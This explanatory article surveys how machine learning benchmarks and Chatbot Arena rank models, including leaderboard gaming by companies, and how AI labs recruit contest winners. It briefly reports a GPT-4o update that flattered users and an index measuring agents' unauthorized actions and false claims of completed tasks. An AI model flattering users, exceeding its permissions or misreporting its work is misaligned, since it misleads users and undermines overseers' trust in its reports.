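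The team measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers are spread evenly over the datasets and close to 1 when nearly all use the same one. If 100 papers use four datasets, and 70 use one while 10 use each of the others, the coefficient is 0.45. The team found that concentration had been rising since 2015. Most communities had created datasets for their own task, but their papers more often used datasets borrowed from a different task. Datasets from about 12 of the roughly 400 institutions that had made them accounted for at least half of all use.

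Koch says that a researcher who knows of a more suitable dataset may still borrow a famous one because reviewers will recognise it. The borrowed data then determine which question the research answers. Koch also calls this borrowing a subtle way for elite institutions to shape the questions a field asks, but acknowledges that the study did not test whether the practice had distorted results or caused harm. Language researchers created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer than other groups, including those in computer vision.

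To study the field's priorities, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, line by line. They noted how authors justified their work and which qualities they praised. Performance was among the qualities praised most often, along with generalization, quantitative evidence and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

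These figures are better evidence than most for the charge that researchers neglected safety, but they have limits. An author can care about harm without discussing it in an eight-page paper on an algorithm, and the most recent papers in the sample are from 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors for a broader impact statement. The study also does not show that benchmarks caused the omission, since theory papers seldom discuss harm either.

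### Faults in the measurement

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers that had re-examined evaluations in different parts of machine learning. They distinguish faults inside a benchmark, which make its scores unreliable, from a poor match between the benchmark and the problem it represents. Only the poor match concerns problem formulation, while better statistics and more careful experiments can fix the internal faults.

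Overfitting to reused test sets turned out to be a minor measurement problem. Liao and colleagues found little or none on several popular benchmarks, including SQuAD. Weak comparisons distorted results much more, because authors tune their own method carefully but run older ones with ordinary settings, which makes the new method appear better. In recommender systems, researchers re-examining earlier results found that a well-tuned version of matrix factorization, the method Simon Funk had popularised during the Netflix Prize, beat all the newer methods they tested. In document search, a method from 2004 still outperformed every neural network developed up to 2019.

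Some papers still bold the highest score in their own table when a simple method has already scored higher elsewhere. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected published results on graphs, which are data about things and the links between them. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on a dataset called Cornell, every specialised method scored below the best known result for a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that ignores the links.

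Small choices in scoring matter too. Machine translation researchers use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a program's output shares with a human translation. Changing its settings can shift a score by up to 1.8 points, far more than the 0.14 points that separated first and second place on one dataset. Even so, 82% of translation papers from 2019 and 2020 reported only BLEU, although researchers had proposed 108 other metrics in the previous decade.

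### A winner for every choice of tasks

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method must first win a lottery for benchmarks that happen to suit it. They ranked about 55 models with scores on all eight SuperGLUE tasks, using different subsets of those tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners.

The table below gives some of their results for ten of the models, all variants of similar network designs. "Vanilla" is the standard Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT.

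| SuperGLUE tasks averaged | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Universal | Switch | Adaptive Softmax |
| Word senses | MoE | Switch | Vanilla |
| Entailment, word senses, pronouns | Switch | MoE | Adaptive Softmax |
| Entailment, word senses, yes/no questions | MoE | Switch | Vanilla |
| All eight | Switch | MoE | Adaptive Softmax |

The third and fourth rows differ by a single task, and replacing pronouns with yes/no questions moves MoE from second place to first. An author who preferred MoE could defend the fourth row's selection as easily as the third's. Universal ranks first on pronouns but fifth over all eight tasks.

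Part of this instability is noise. The pronoun task has 146 test examples, so a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 3.3 points. With dozens of similar models, luck probably plays a large part in which one wins that task. The plain average makes this worse by giving every task equal weight, so one pronoun question counts about 68 times as much as one of the 10,000 questions in SuperGLUE's news-reading task. Larger test sets would reduce the noise, but benchmark designers would still have to choose which abilities should count and how much.

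However, three of the ten models never reached the top five for any selection the paper lists, and Dehghani and colleagues accept that a group of benchmarks is good at weeding out weak designs. This fits the finding from ImageNet, and Hardt's account of it, that rankings are reliable when the differences between models are large but not when they are small. The trouble comes from the convention of rewarding a narrow first place with publication.

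Seven of GLUE's tasks compare two pieces of text, which suits transformers because they can relate every word of one text to every word of the other. Dehghani and colleagues also suggest that different but equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on other types of network. This can't be tested, but transformers have since done so well on so many other tasks that GLUE probably hastened their rise more than it caused it.

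### Costs that a ranking leaves out

Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky (2020) framed the objection about cost in economic terms. In their account, a leaderboard and a user both get some value from a model, but only the user pays to run it. Suppose one model answers 90.0% of questions correctly for 1 cent per thousand questions, and another answers 90.3% for 10 cents. The leaderboard ranks the second model higher. A company with ten million questions a day would pay $1,000 a day for it instead of $100 and get 30,000 more right answers, at 3 cents for each extra one. Whether the second model is the better choice depends on how much a right answer is worth to the company.

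They also note that a leaderboard rewards only a new best score. A model that equals the leader at a tenth of the cost gets no credit, though it may be the most useful advance of the year. Their remedy is to publish size, speed and energy use beside accuracy. Dynabench, a testing platform, goes further by letting users produce their own ranking, with their own weights for accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. This criticism is mainly about measurement, since extra columns can largely answer it, although somebody still has to decide which measures to include.

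### Tests that claim to be general

The broadest criticism concerns the word "general" in GLUE's full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything. The paper argues that DARPA's common task framework made sense because its tasks were narrow and practical, such as transcribing speech. Those tests could be compared with the jobs they represented, which isn't possible for a test of "language understanding".

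They first claim that GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of convenience, whereas a test of general ability should start from a theory of what understanding language requires and sample it systematically. The SuperGLUE team's account largely confirms this, since licences, formats and the weaknesses of existing models helped decide which tasks went in. The tests are also entirely in English and contain no conversation with another person. In terms of construct validity, they measure how well a model does on these tasks and little else.

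A further claim is that such scores mislead people outside research, and the evidence is a single strong example. Microsoft announced that DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Microsoft is partly to blame, because the benchmark's makers had been more careful. They wrote, when models passed the human score on GLUE, that much remained to be done towards its larger goals.

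Raji and colleagues also claim that no dataset could ever measure general ability, which is harder to accept. GLUE's designers bet that models with reusable knowledge of language would do better across its tasks. The pretrained models that topped its leaderboard led directly to the ones that now write essays and computer programs, tasks GLUE never tested. Its ranking evidently carried some information about general ability, even though its comparison with people was misleading.

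### SOTA-chasing

Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni gave the pursuit of top scores its common name in *Emerging Trends: SOTA-Chasing* (2022). Church had watched the DARPA evaluations revive the field. He and Kordoni argue that SOTA-chasing crowds out better opportunities, such as work with other disciplines, and that claims of superhuman performance could raise expectations so high that funding collapses again. They blame the practice on weak leadership and poor reviewing. AI funding and capabilities have grown greatly since 2022, so the warning about funding looks mistaken so far. The argument about crowding out is hard to test because there is no record of the work researchers would otherwise have done.

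Complaints about papers that offer small variations on existing methods are older than online leaderboards. Raji and colleagues cite Lorenza Saitta, who criticised these "dull papers" in 1995. Leaderboards may have made such papers easier to write and to judge.

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, considers how the habit of ranking models by score affects a field's sense of time. Researchers can use rankings to settle arguments quickly and test an idea within hours of having it. Once scores approach the maximum, somebody makes a harder test of the same kind and scores start rising again, as happened when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Campolo proposes, as a hypothesis for further study, that researchers come to expect the future to be more of the present, and that theoretical disputes stay unresolved because nobody needs to resolve them. The GLUE team called its average score a "single-number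 target metric", and Campolo remarks that the phrase may trouble readers who know Goodhart's law.

The position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* proposes an alternative to chasing scores. Its author, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, wants researchers to start with a claim about how models work, derive a pattern that should appear if the claim is true, and design an experiment to look for it. In a hypothetical example, researchers test whether language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. They would give several models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens, or word fragments, from 200 private documents and measure how similar the output is to the prompt. The control would be a model without the mechanism thought to cause the effect. Similarity should rise with prompt length in the other models and stay flat in the control. Older, smaller models would be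 enough, so a group with little money could take part.

Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges the main objection to his proposal, that a researcher can design a private experiment, even unconsciously, to confirm a favourite idea. A shared benchmark is harder to skew. He answers that predictions and controls fixed in advance can be just as strict. They can, but reviewers would have to judge each experiment on its merits, which takes more time and skill than reading a table. The paper's three real examples were also well known and widely cited under the existing norms, so those norms cannot have shut out such work entirely. The proposal does bear on problem formulation, since it asks reviewers to reward the choice of question.

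### Frictionless reproducibility

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho makes a strong case for the system. He attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code and competing on common tasks. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can download another group's work, run it, confirm the score and start improving it the same day. In most sciences, repeating an experiment takes months, and few people try.

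Campolo quotes an earlier statement of this view by Donoho, who says the fields where machine learning has succeeded are "essentially those fields where CTF [the common task framework] has been applied systematically". The observation fits speech and ImageNet, but the link could also run the other way, since problems with clear right answers are easier to score and may also be easier for machines to learn.

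Researchers share less than the word "frictionless" implies. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) counted how many accepted papers at leading conferences had public code. At one of them, 1,834 of 3,827 papers (48%) in 2025 had public code for testing the method, a share that had barely changed since 2022. Another group, using its own criteria, found code for only 20% of papers from three conferences in 2024. Many researchers also publish the code for training a model but not the trained model, so anyone who wants to check the score must first pay to train it. Where code was public, users reported few problems reproducing results, which is mildly encouraging, though it may only mean that few had tried.

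Ben Recht, who had compared deep learning to alchemy and later helped rebuild ImageNet's test set, wrote a commentary on Donoho's essay. Recht agrees that the method works remarkably well and thinks it really does explain the field's progress. But he cautions that it works only for goals that researchers can approach by hill climbing. It doesn't help where no quick score exists, which some researchers say is the case in AI safety.

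SuperGLUE required every task to have an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgment. It excluded some text-generation tasks because metrics such as BLEU were too crude, and none of its final eight tasks requires a model to write text. The best-known test of language understanding therefore didn't measure writing, which soon became one of the main uses of language models.

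## Chatbot Arena and the ranking of commercial models

By 2023 people were using language models to write emails, programs, summaries and poems, open-ended tasks that SuperGLUE had left out. Two good plans for a week in Lisbon may have few words in common, so they can't be graded against an answer key. In April 2023 a group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. AI companies began citing their models' rankings on it when they released new ones. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

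### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types any request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers, labelled only A and B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before choosing A, B, a tie or neither. After the vote, the site reveals which models wrote the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among the voters, notes that hiding the names prevents people from judging a model by its reputation.

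Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked people to compare answers because they could not expect strangers to score answers on the same scale. They also wanted a steady supply of new questions, since a model may have trained on the questions in a fixed test. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

Counting wins alone would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a rating R. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

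P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. A lead of 200 points means 76%, and a lead of 20 points only 53%. The method can compare two models that have never met through the opponents they share.

Ratings have sampling error. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

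To check the voters' judgment, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles from each of two pairings and gave them to Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each and looked up the facts. The students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. These lapses helped the weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the votes against Meta's much smaller Llama 2 13B, but the two students gave it 87% and 89% of theirs. On the site's rating scale, the students' verdicts imply a lead of 330 to 370 points, compared with about 255 for the votes.

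### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released two models in its Llama 4 series and let anyone download their weights (the trained parameters). It advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for the larger one, Maverick, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers noticed in Meta's fine print that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Meta had not released that version for download.

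The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when the operators adjusted the ratings for style. They then tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

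Unlike Baidu's team in the ImageNet affair, Meta had broken no explicit rule. Its spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and another executive denied a rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, as admitting that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The ranking had impressed Simon Willison, an independent researcher, but he told The Verge that the score was worthless to anyone who could not use the model that earned it.

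### What voters reward

Statisticians can estimate how much style is worth by adding a term to the rating formula. Suppose z is 1 when A's answer is the longer one and −1 when B's is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + sz)/400))

Here s is the advantage, in rating points, of giving the longer answer, estimated together with the ratings. If the longer answer wins 55% of the battles between equally good models, s is about 35. A model that always wrote longer answers than its rivals would then gain about 35 points from length alone, and the extra term removes them.

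The operators have also found less obvious voting habits. In spring 2026 they began turning some ordinary chats on the site into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in these battles favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The operators added a term to correct for each habit. Such corrections work only for features that somebody has thought of and can measure. They also require deciding what counts as bias, since some people do want longer answers.

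Agreeableness is harder to measure than length, and the clearest evidence that training on users' approval can change a model comes from outside Chatbot Arena. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings came from ChatGPT, but like Arena votes, they were quick judgments by the people who had asked the questions, who may not notice that a pleasing answer is wrong.

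The ratings also depend on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues had a language model compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations, so its lead shrinks as more visitors ask for film recommendations. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

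### Private testing

Companies could test models on the site under false names before releasing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 such variants on the main site and another 16 on its image section before the release of Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten. A company saw its variants' ratings privately and could publish the best one and withdraw the others.

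Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it, an approximate method because models sometimes answer incorrectly. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in few battles. They saw no private tests by university laboratories. The site's operators replied that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

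The top-ranked model had also been changing suspiciously fast. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model on November 20, and another Google model the next day. Developing a model takes much longer than a week, so Singh and colleagues infer that the companies had several variants ready and were choosing among them.

### The best of 27

Suppose that all 27 of a company's variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the company publishes the highest. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 27 will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the truth. The expected gain grows slowly with the number of variants:

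| Equally good variants | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 22 points raises a model's expected win rate against an equally rated model only from 50% to 53%, but it can move the model up several places where ratings are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that may choose among its results can benefit from this noise by picking the highest rating.

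Real variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the top one gains partly by luck and partly by finding a better model. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is 11, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²), or about 18.6. The highest measured rating among 27 variants will then be about 37 points above average. On average, 15²/(15² + 11²), or 65%, of that lead reflects real quality, and the remaining 13 points or so are luck. The operators therefore have some reason to say that the site helps companies find their best models, but a rival that enters only one model gains nothing from this selection.

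The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The two figures cannot both be right for the same set of models, because the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The operators point out that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

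They add that the gain from luck fades as new votes arrive. If a model collects as many votes after its release as before, about half of the gain remains, and later votes dilute it further. The new votes serve the same purpose as the second hidden test set that Netflix and Kaggle used to limit overfitting through repeated submissions. But they arrive too late to affect the launch announcement, when a high rank is most valuable to a company.

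### Training on the site's conversations

Companies also receive data from the battles, because a company that runs its model on its own servers sees every request the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena responded that open models had 40.9% of the battles. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately. Including those models' 8.9% brings the open total to 38.6%.

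The shares differ partly because the site shows some models more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka never had more than 3.3%. The operators say they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Old requests help a company prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site's visitors, and used a language model to judge the answers.

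| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies' scores did not rise on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the copies had overfitted to the site. Arena replied that the experiment used no human votes, though ArenaHard's results agree closely with the site's ranking. The experiment does show that training on visitors' requests makes a model much better at answering similar ones. That improvement may be genuine, since better answers to everyday requests need not raise an exam score. Singh and colleagues did not find any company training this way, but the site shares conversations with developers "to help them improve their models", so some developers presumably train on them.

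### New rules

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap variants at, for example, three per company. They also asked them to sample models more fairly and disclose which ones the site had retired. Of 243 public models, the operators officially listed 47 as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because requests change over time. Russian requests grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left early would keep a rating from when few requests were in Russian. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that all votes come from the same kind of contest.

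The operators accepted some of the requests. In Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the rules as of April 30, 2026, they promise to publish a list of retired models. A company that wants a model ranked just before its release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the operators remove the model until they can test the public version, which closes the loophole that Meta used.

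Companies may still test several private variants, with no fixed cap, and withdraw the ones they dislike after seeing the results privately. Under the 2026 rule, the operators label the rating of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes. In their first reply to Singh and colleagues, they had proposed a threshold of 2,000 votes, but only for launches with more than ten variants.

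### Distrust and continued use

*The Trust Paradox*, the interview study of eight computer scientists, reports that all of them distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. One said rankings helped "limit my search space" before they tried models personally. Seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed tests, and one cited the Llama 4 episode. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, partly because real users write the requests. Exam scores meant little to those outside language research, one of whom could not tell what the difference between 68% and 72% on MMLU meant.

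The interviews support a weaker conclusion than the paradox in the title. Five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and one said, "I've never checked it". The interviewer showed them examples, so their preference for voting may be a first impression. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. A ranking can still influence them indirectly if those colleagues have looked at it.

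Willison told The Verge more bluntly that the site owed its standing to the fact that "all of the other ones suck". A voter's preference at least resembles what a company wants to know about a chatbot. Seven of the eight interviewees wanted leaderboards to show prices as well. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had criticised the same omission in 2020.

### A business with competitors

Chatbot Arena began as a university project, though its early backers included Google and Microsoft, whose models it ranked. Its operators formed a company in 2025, raised $100 million that May, and raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note for investors, warns that laboratories in the public ranking also pay the company for private evaluations. It doesn't allege that anyone has bought a better place, but the company now depends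 on the firms it ranks, whereas NIST did not depend on the firms whose speech recognisers it scored.

Chatbot Arena's ranking also has rivals, such as the index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of many tests. In November 2026 Arena's operators added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the text ranking, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). That month Artificial Analysis placed the same two models first and second on its index. Longer or friendlier answers are less likely to help a model on the index, but it depends on fixed questions, a weakness that voting was meant to avoid.

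In June 2026 Arena moved beyond votes by opening a ranking of agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The ranking is based partly on what users do, such as downloading a finished file or telling the agent it is wrong. One of its measures, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got everything right the first time could not score. The operators changed the measure in September to judge every turn of the conversation.

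Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that Chatbot Arena's votes measured helpfulness but not safety. In October 2026 its operators introduced an Alignment Index, which uses sessions with real users to measure how often agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceive users about having completed a task.

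## Contest results as a hiring criterion at AI laboratories

According to their own announcements and job postings, some AI companies recruit students who did well in the olympiads or the ICPC, and others recruit top Kaggle competitors. It is much less clear whether contest winners then do better AI research, because most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from one disputed analysis at Google.

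### What employers have put in writing

In *Team update*, an early staff announcement, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed eight new colleagues and mentioned the contest backgrounds of three. Marcin Andrychowicz had three IOI gold medals and had been a top participant in the ICPC and on TopCoder, a site for programming contests. Rafał Józefowicz had started out in competitive programming and finance. Prafulla Dhariwal, still an undergraduate at MIT, had won gold in the mathematics, physics and astronomy olympiads. Andrychowicz and Józefowicz had worked on deep learning for only about a year, but Brockman could already point to results from both.

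Contests were one of several routes into OpenAI. When Brockman introduced Jie Tang, he cited five years of engineering at Dropbox, and for Paul Christiano he cited extensive writing on AI safety and two awards for theoretical papers. Still, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) note in *Finding Young Einsteins* that Brockman and two other members of the founding team, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had all taken part in olympiads.

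By 2026 OpenAI had a formal program for hiring students and recent graduates. Its posting, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, offered $295,000 a year plus equity for a job that started with a one-month bootcamp. The posting urged people who had done well in the IMO, the IOI, the ICPC or the Putnam (a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates) to apply. It listed contest results among the preferred qualifications, beside research, independent projects and success in OpenAI's own challenges. The minimum requirements were problem-solving ability, some mathematics and signs of learning quickly, so an applicant without a medal could qualify.

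OpenAI justified the program by calling exceptional reasoning ability "one of the strongest predictors of success in frontier AI research". That claim supports hiring by contest rank only if contests identify strong reasoners and strong reasoners make good AI researchers. OpenAI gave no data for either assumption in the posting.

Some companies recruit successful Kaggle competitors, including people who came from finance and business reporting. The chip maker NVIDIA employs a team called the Kaggle Grandmasters of NVIDIA, after the site's highest title. In a job posting, NVIDIA described the team's work as solving the company's hardest applied problems and developing winning entries for leading competitions. One member, Kazuki Onodera, found Kaggle in 2015 while building predictive models of Japanese banks as a financial consultant. According to NVIDIA, Onodera became a grandmaster four years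 later, after winning five gold medals. The software company H2O.ai says in *Meet our Kaggle Grandmasters* that it employs 24 of the world's roughly 400 grandmasters. One of them, Branden Murray, has a finance degree and used to write business reports for a home warranty firm.

Both companies are promoting themselves on these pages, but the careers fit what the AAAS abstract on DARPA's contests suggested about lower barriers to entry. Kaggle contests are also closer to the job than olympiads, since contestants train models on messy data. Sometimes the company can use the contest entry too. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how a team that included a grandmaster won a Kaggle contest for models that solve mathematics problems. NVIDIA then used data and techniques from the winning system to train Llama Nemotron Ultra, one of its released models.

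### Where the medallists went

Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures made the largest count of medallists' careers, covering about 18,000 medallists from the mathematics, informatics and physics olympiads over 25 years. Das traced about half of them. *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么?* ("What did the world's smartest children do when they grew up?"), by 美国创业者 (2026), a user of the Chinese site Weibo, summarises the results. Google was the largest employer, with 6%. The trading firm Jane Street had 47 medallists, OpenAI 38 and Anthropic 15.

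OpenAI ranked fifth among all employers, although it was founded only in 2015. Still, the 53 people at two laboratories were only about 0.6% of the roughly 9,000 people Das traced. Among those who had finished their studies, 36% were in academia, 22% in software and technology, and 12% in finance.

These figures are rough. People at famous companies usually have public profiles and are easier to find than, say, schoolteachers, so the untraced half probably differs from the traced half. Das also searched with AI agents, according to the blog post *Where have the international math olympiad gold medalists ended up*, and agents can confuse people who share a name. The blog's author had earlier counted IMO gold medallists alone, by hand. OpenAI was among the four companies that had recruited the most in that count too, according to a 2025 update, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold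 Medallists Ended up*.

An earlier part of the series, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, found that gold medallists were becoming less likely to take a doctorate. Between 75% and 95% of those from the late 1990s did so, compared with 60% to 80% of those from the early 2010s. The blogger's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance had become more attractive. A reader who had competed in olympiads said that trading firms start recruiting early, by sponsoring the contests and inviting contestants to apply once they reach university.

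Laboratories also hire medallists as tutors, who write proofs for AI models to learn from. The 2025 update collected advertisements for this work, which offered up to $65 an hour. The blogger suspected that several of them were for the same job at the AI company xAI, and doubted that a gold medallist with offers from technology and finance firms would take it.

The evidence for China is even thinner. The Weibo summary names no Chinese laboratory among the medallists' employers, so it doesn't show how common the practice is there. The blogger mentions an analysis of Chinese medallists moving to the United States, which found that many joined the group of computer vision researcher Kaiming He after he moved to MIT in 2024.

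### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The best evidence that contest results predict later research comes from *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020). The paper tracks the doctorates, publications, citations and honours in mathematics of all 4,710 people who competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Including every contestant avoids the bias of studying only those who later succeeded. The paper estimates how each outcome changes with one more point out of 42, comparing contestants from the same country and year.

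| Outcome | All contestants | Change with one more point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 7% | +0.5 points |
| Mathematics publications | 3.3 on average | +2.6% |
| Citations | 35 on average | +4.3% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.9% | +0.12 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 points |

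Scoring ten more points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, slightly less than one standard deviation, was associated with a doctorate rate about ten percentage points higher. Points on problems 3 and 6, the hardest of each day, predicted later success better than points on the others. Each point on those two problems was associated with a doctorate rate 1.3 percentage points higher, compared with 0.9 for each point on the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

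Agarwal and Gaule's most quoted result is that gold medallists who earned a mathematics doctorate were 50 times as likely as other graduates of the top ten departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But fewer than ten people in the sample won one, so the exact multiple is uncertain. The medal goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, and Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang later acknowledged that this may favour people who show promise early.

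The score is a much weaker guide to individuals. Score, country and year together account for only about 15% of the variation in who earned a doctorate, so a laboratory would learn almost nothing from a difference of a few points between two medallists.

Contest results could correlate strongly with later success because the medal itself creates opportunities. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in their *Online Appendix*, compared contestants just above and just below the score needed for a medal or a better medal. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver, and nobody knew the cut-offs while solving the problems. Contestants on either side of a cut-off should be about equally able, so any jump in later success at the cut-off would be due to the medal.

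The study found no jump in the doctorate rate at the medal cut-offs. Crossing a cut-off raised the estimated chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 6.3. For gold alone, the standard error is nearly 16 points, too large for the estimate to be informative. Just reaching bronze even appeared to lower the doctorate rate by 11 points, which is hard to explain and may be chance. The evidence suggests that the medal itself isn't a major factor, at least in academic careers. The comparison can't show whether years of training made contestants better mathematicians, because people on both sides of a cut-off had trained.

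Opportunity also affects later research output. Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. A company that recruits worldwide by contest result might find talented people whom universities have missed, but it would be choosing from a narrow group. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists, and only 10% of contestants in 2018 were women.

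Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extended the work to physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. They matched 37,244 olympiad contestants with the winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful university. IOI gold medallists won at about 17 times the average rate for alumni of ten leading universities, and IMO gold medallists at 70 times that rate.

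The IOI results are the closest to AI, but they rest on only ten prizes, and bronze medallists did slightly better than silver medallists, which is a sign of noise. Among the top 100 contestants of 2000 in each subject, 46% of those in informatics went on to a doctorate, compared with 65% in mathematics. Prizes and doctorates would also miss much of what programmers achieve, such as the creation of the programming language Python by Guido van Rossum, an IMO bronze medallist.

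No published study has tracked the people an AI laboratory hired and compared the research of contest winners with that of their colleagues, though the laboratories have the records to do so. Without such a comparison, OpenAI's claim about its strongest researchers rests on the company's impression of its own staff.

### Google's negative result and its withdrawal

Programmers have long repeated a claim by Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, that winning programming contests predicted worse performance on the job. Norvig said in a talk that the company had found this by applying machine learning to its hiring data. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing solutions fast, whereas the job rewarded people who went slowly and made sure things were right.

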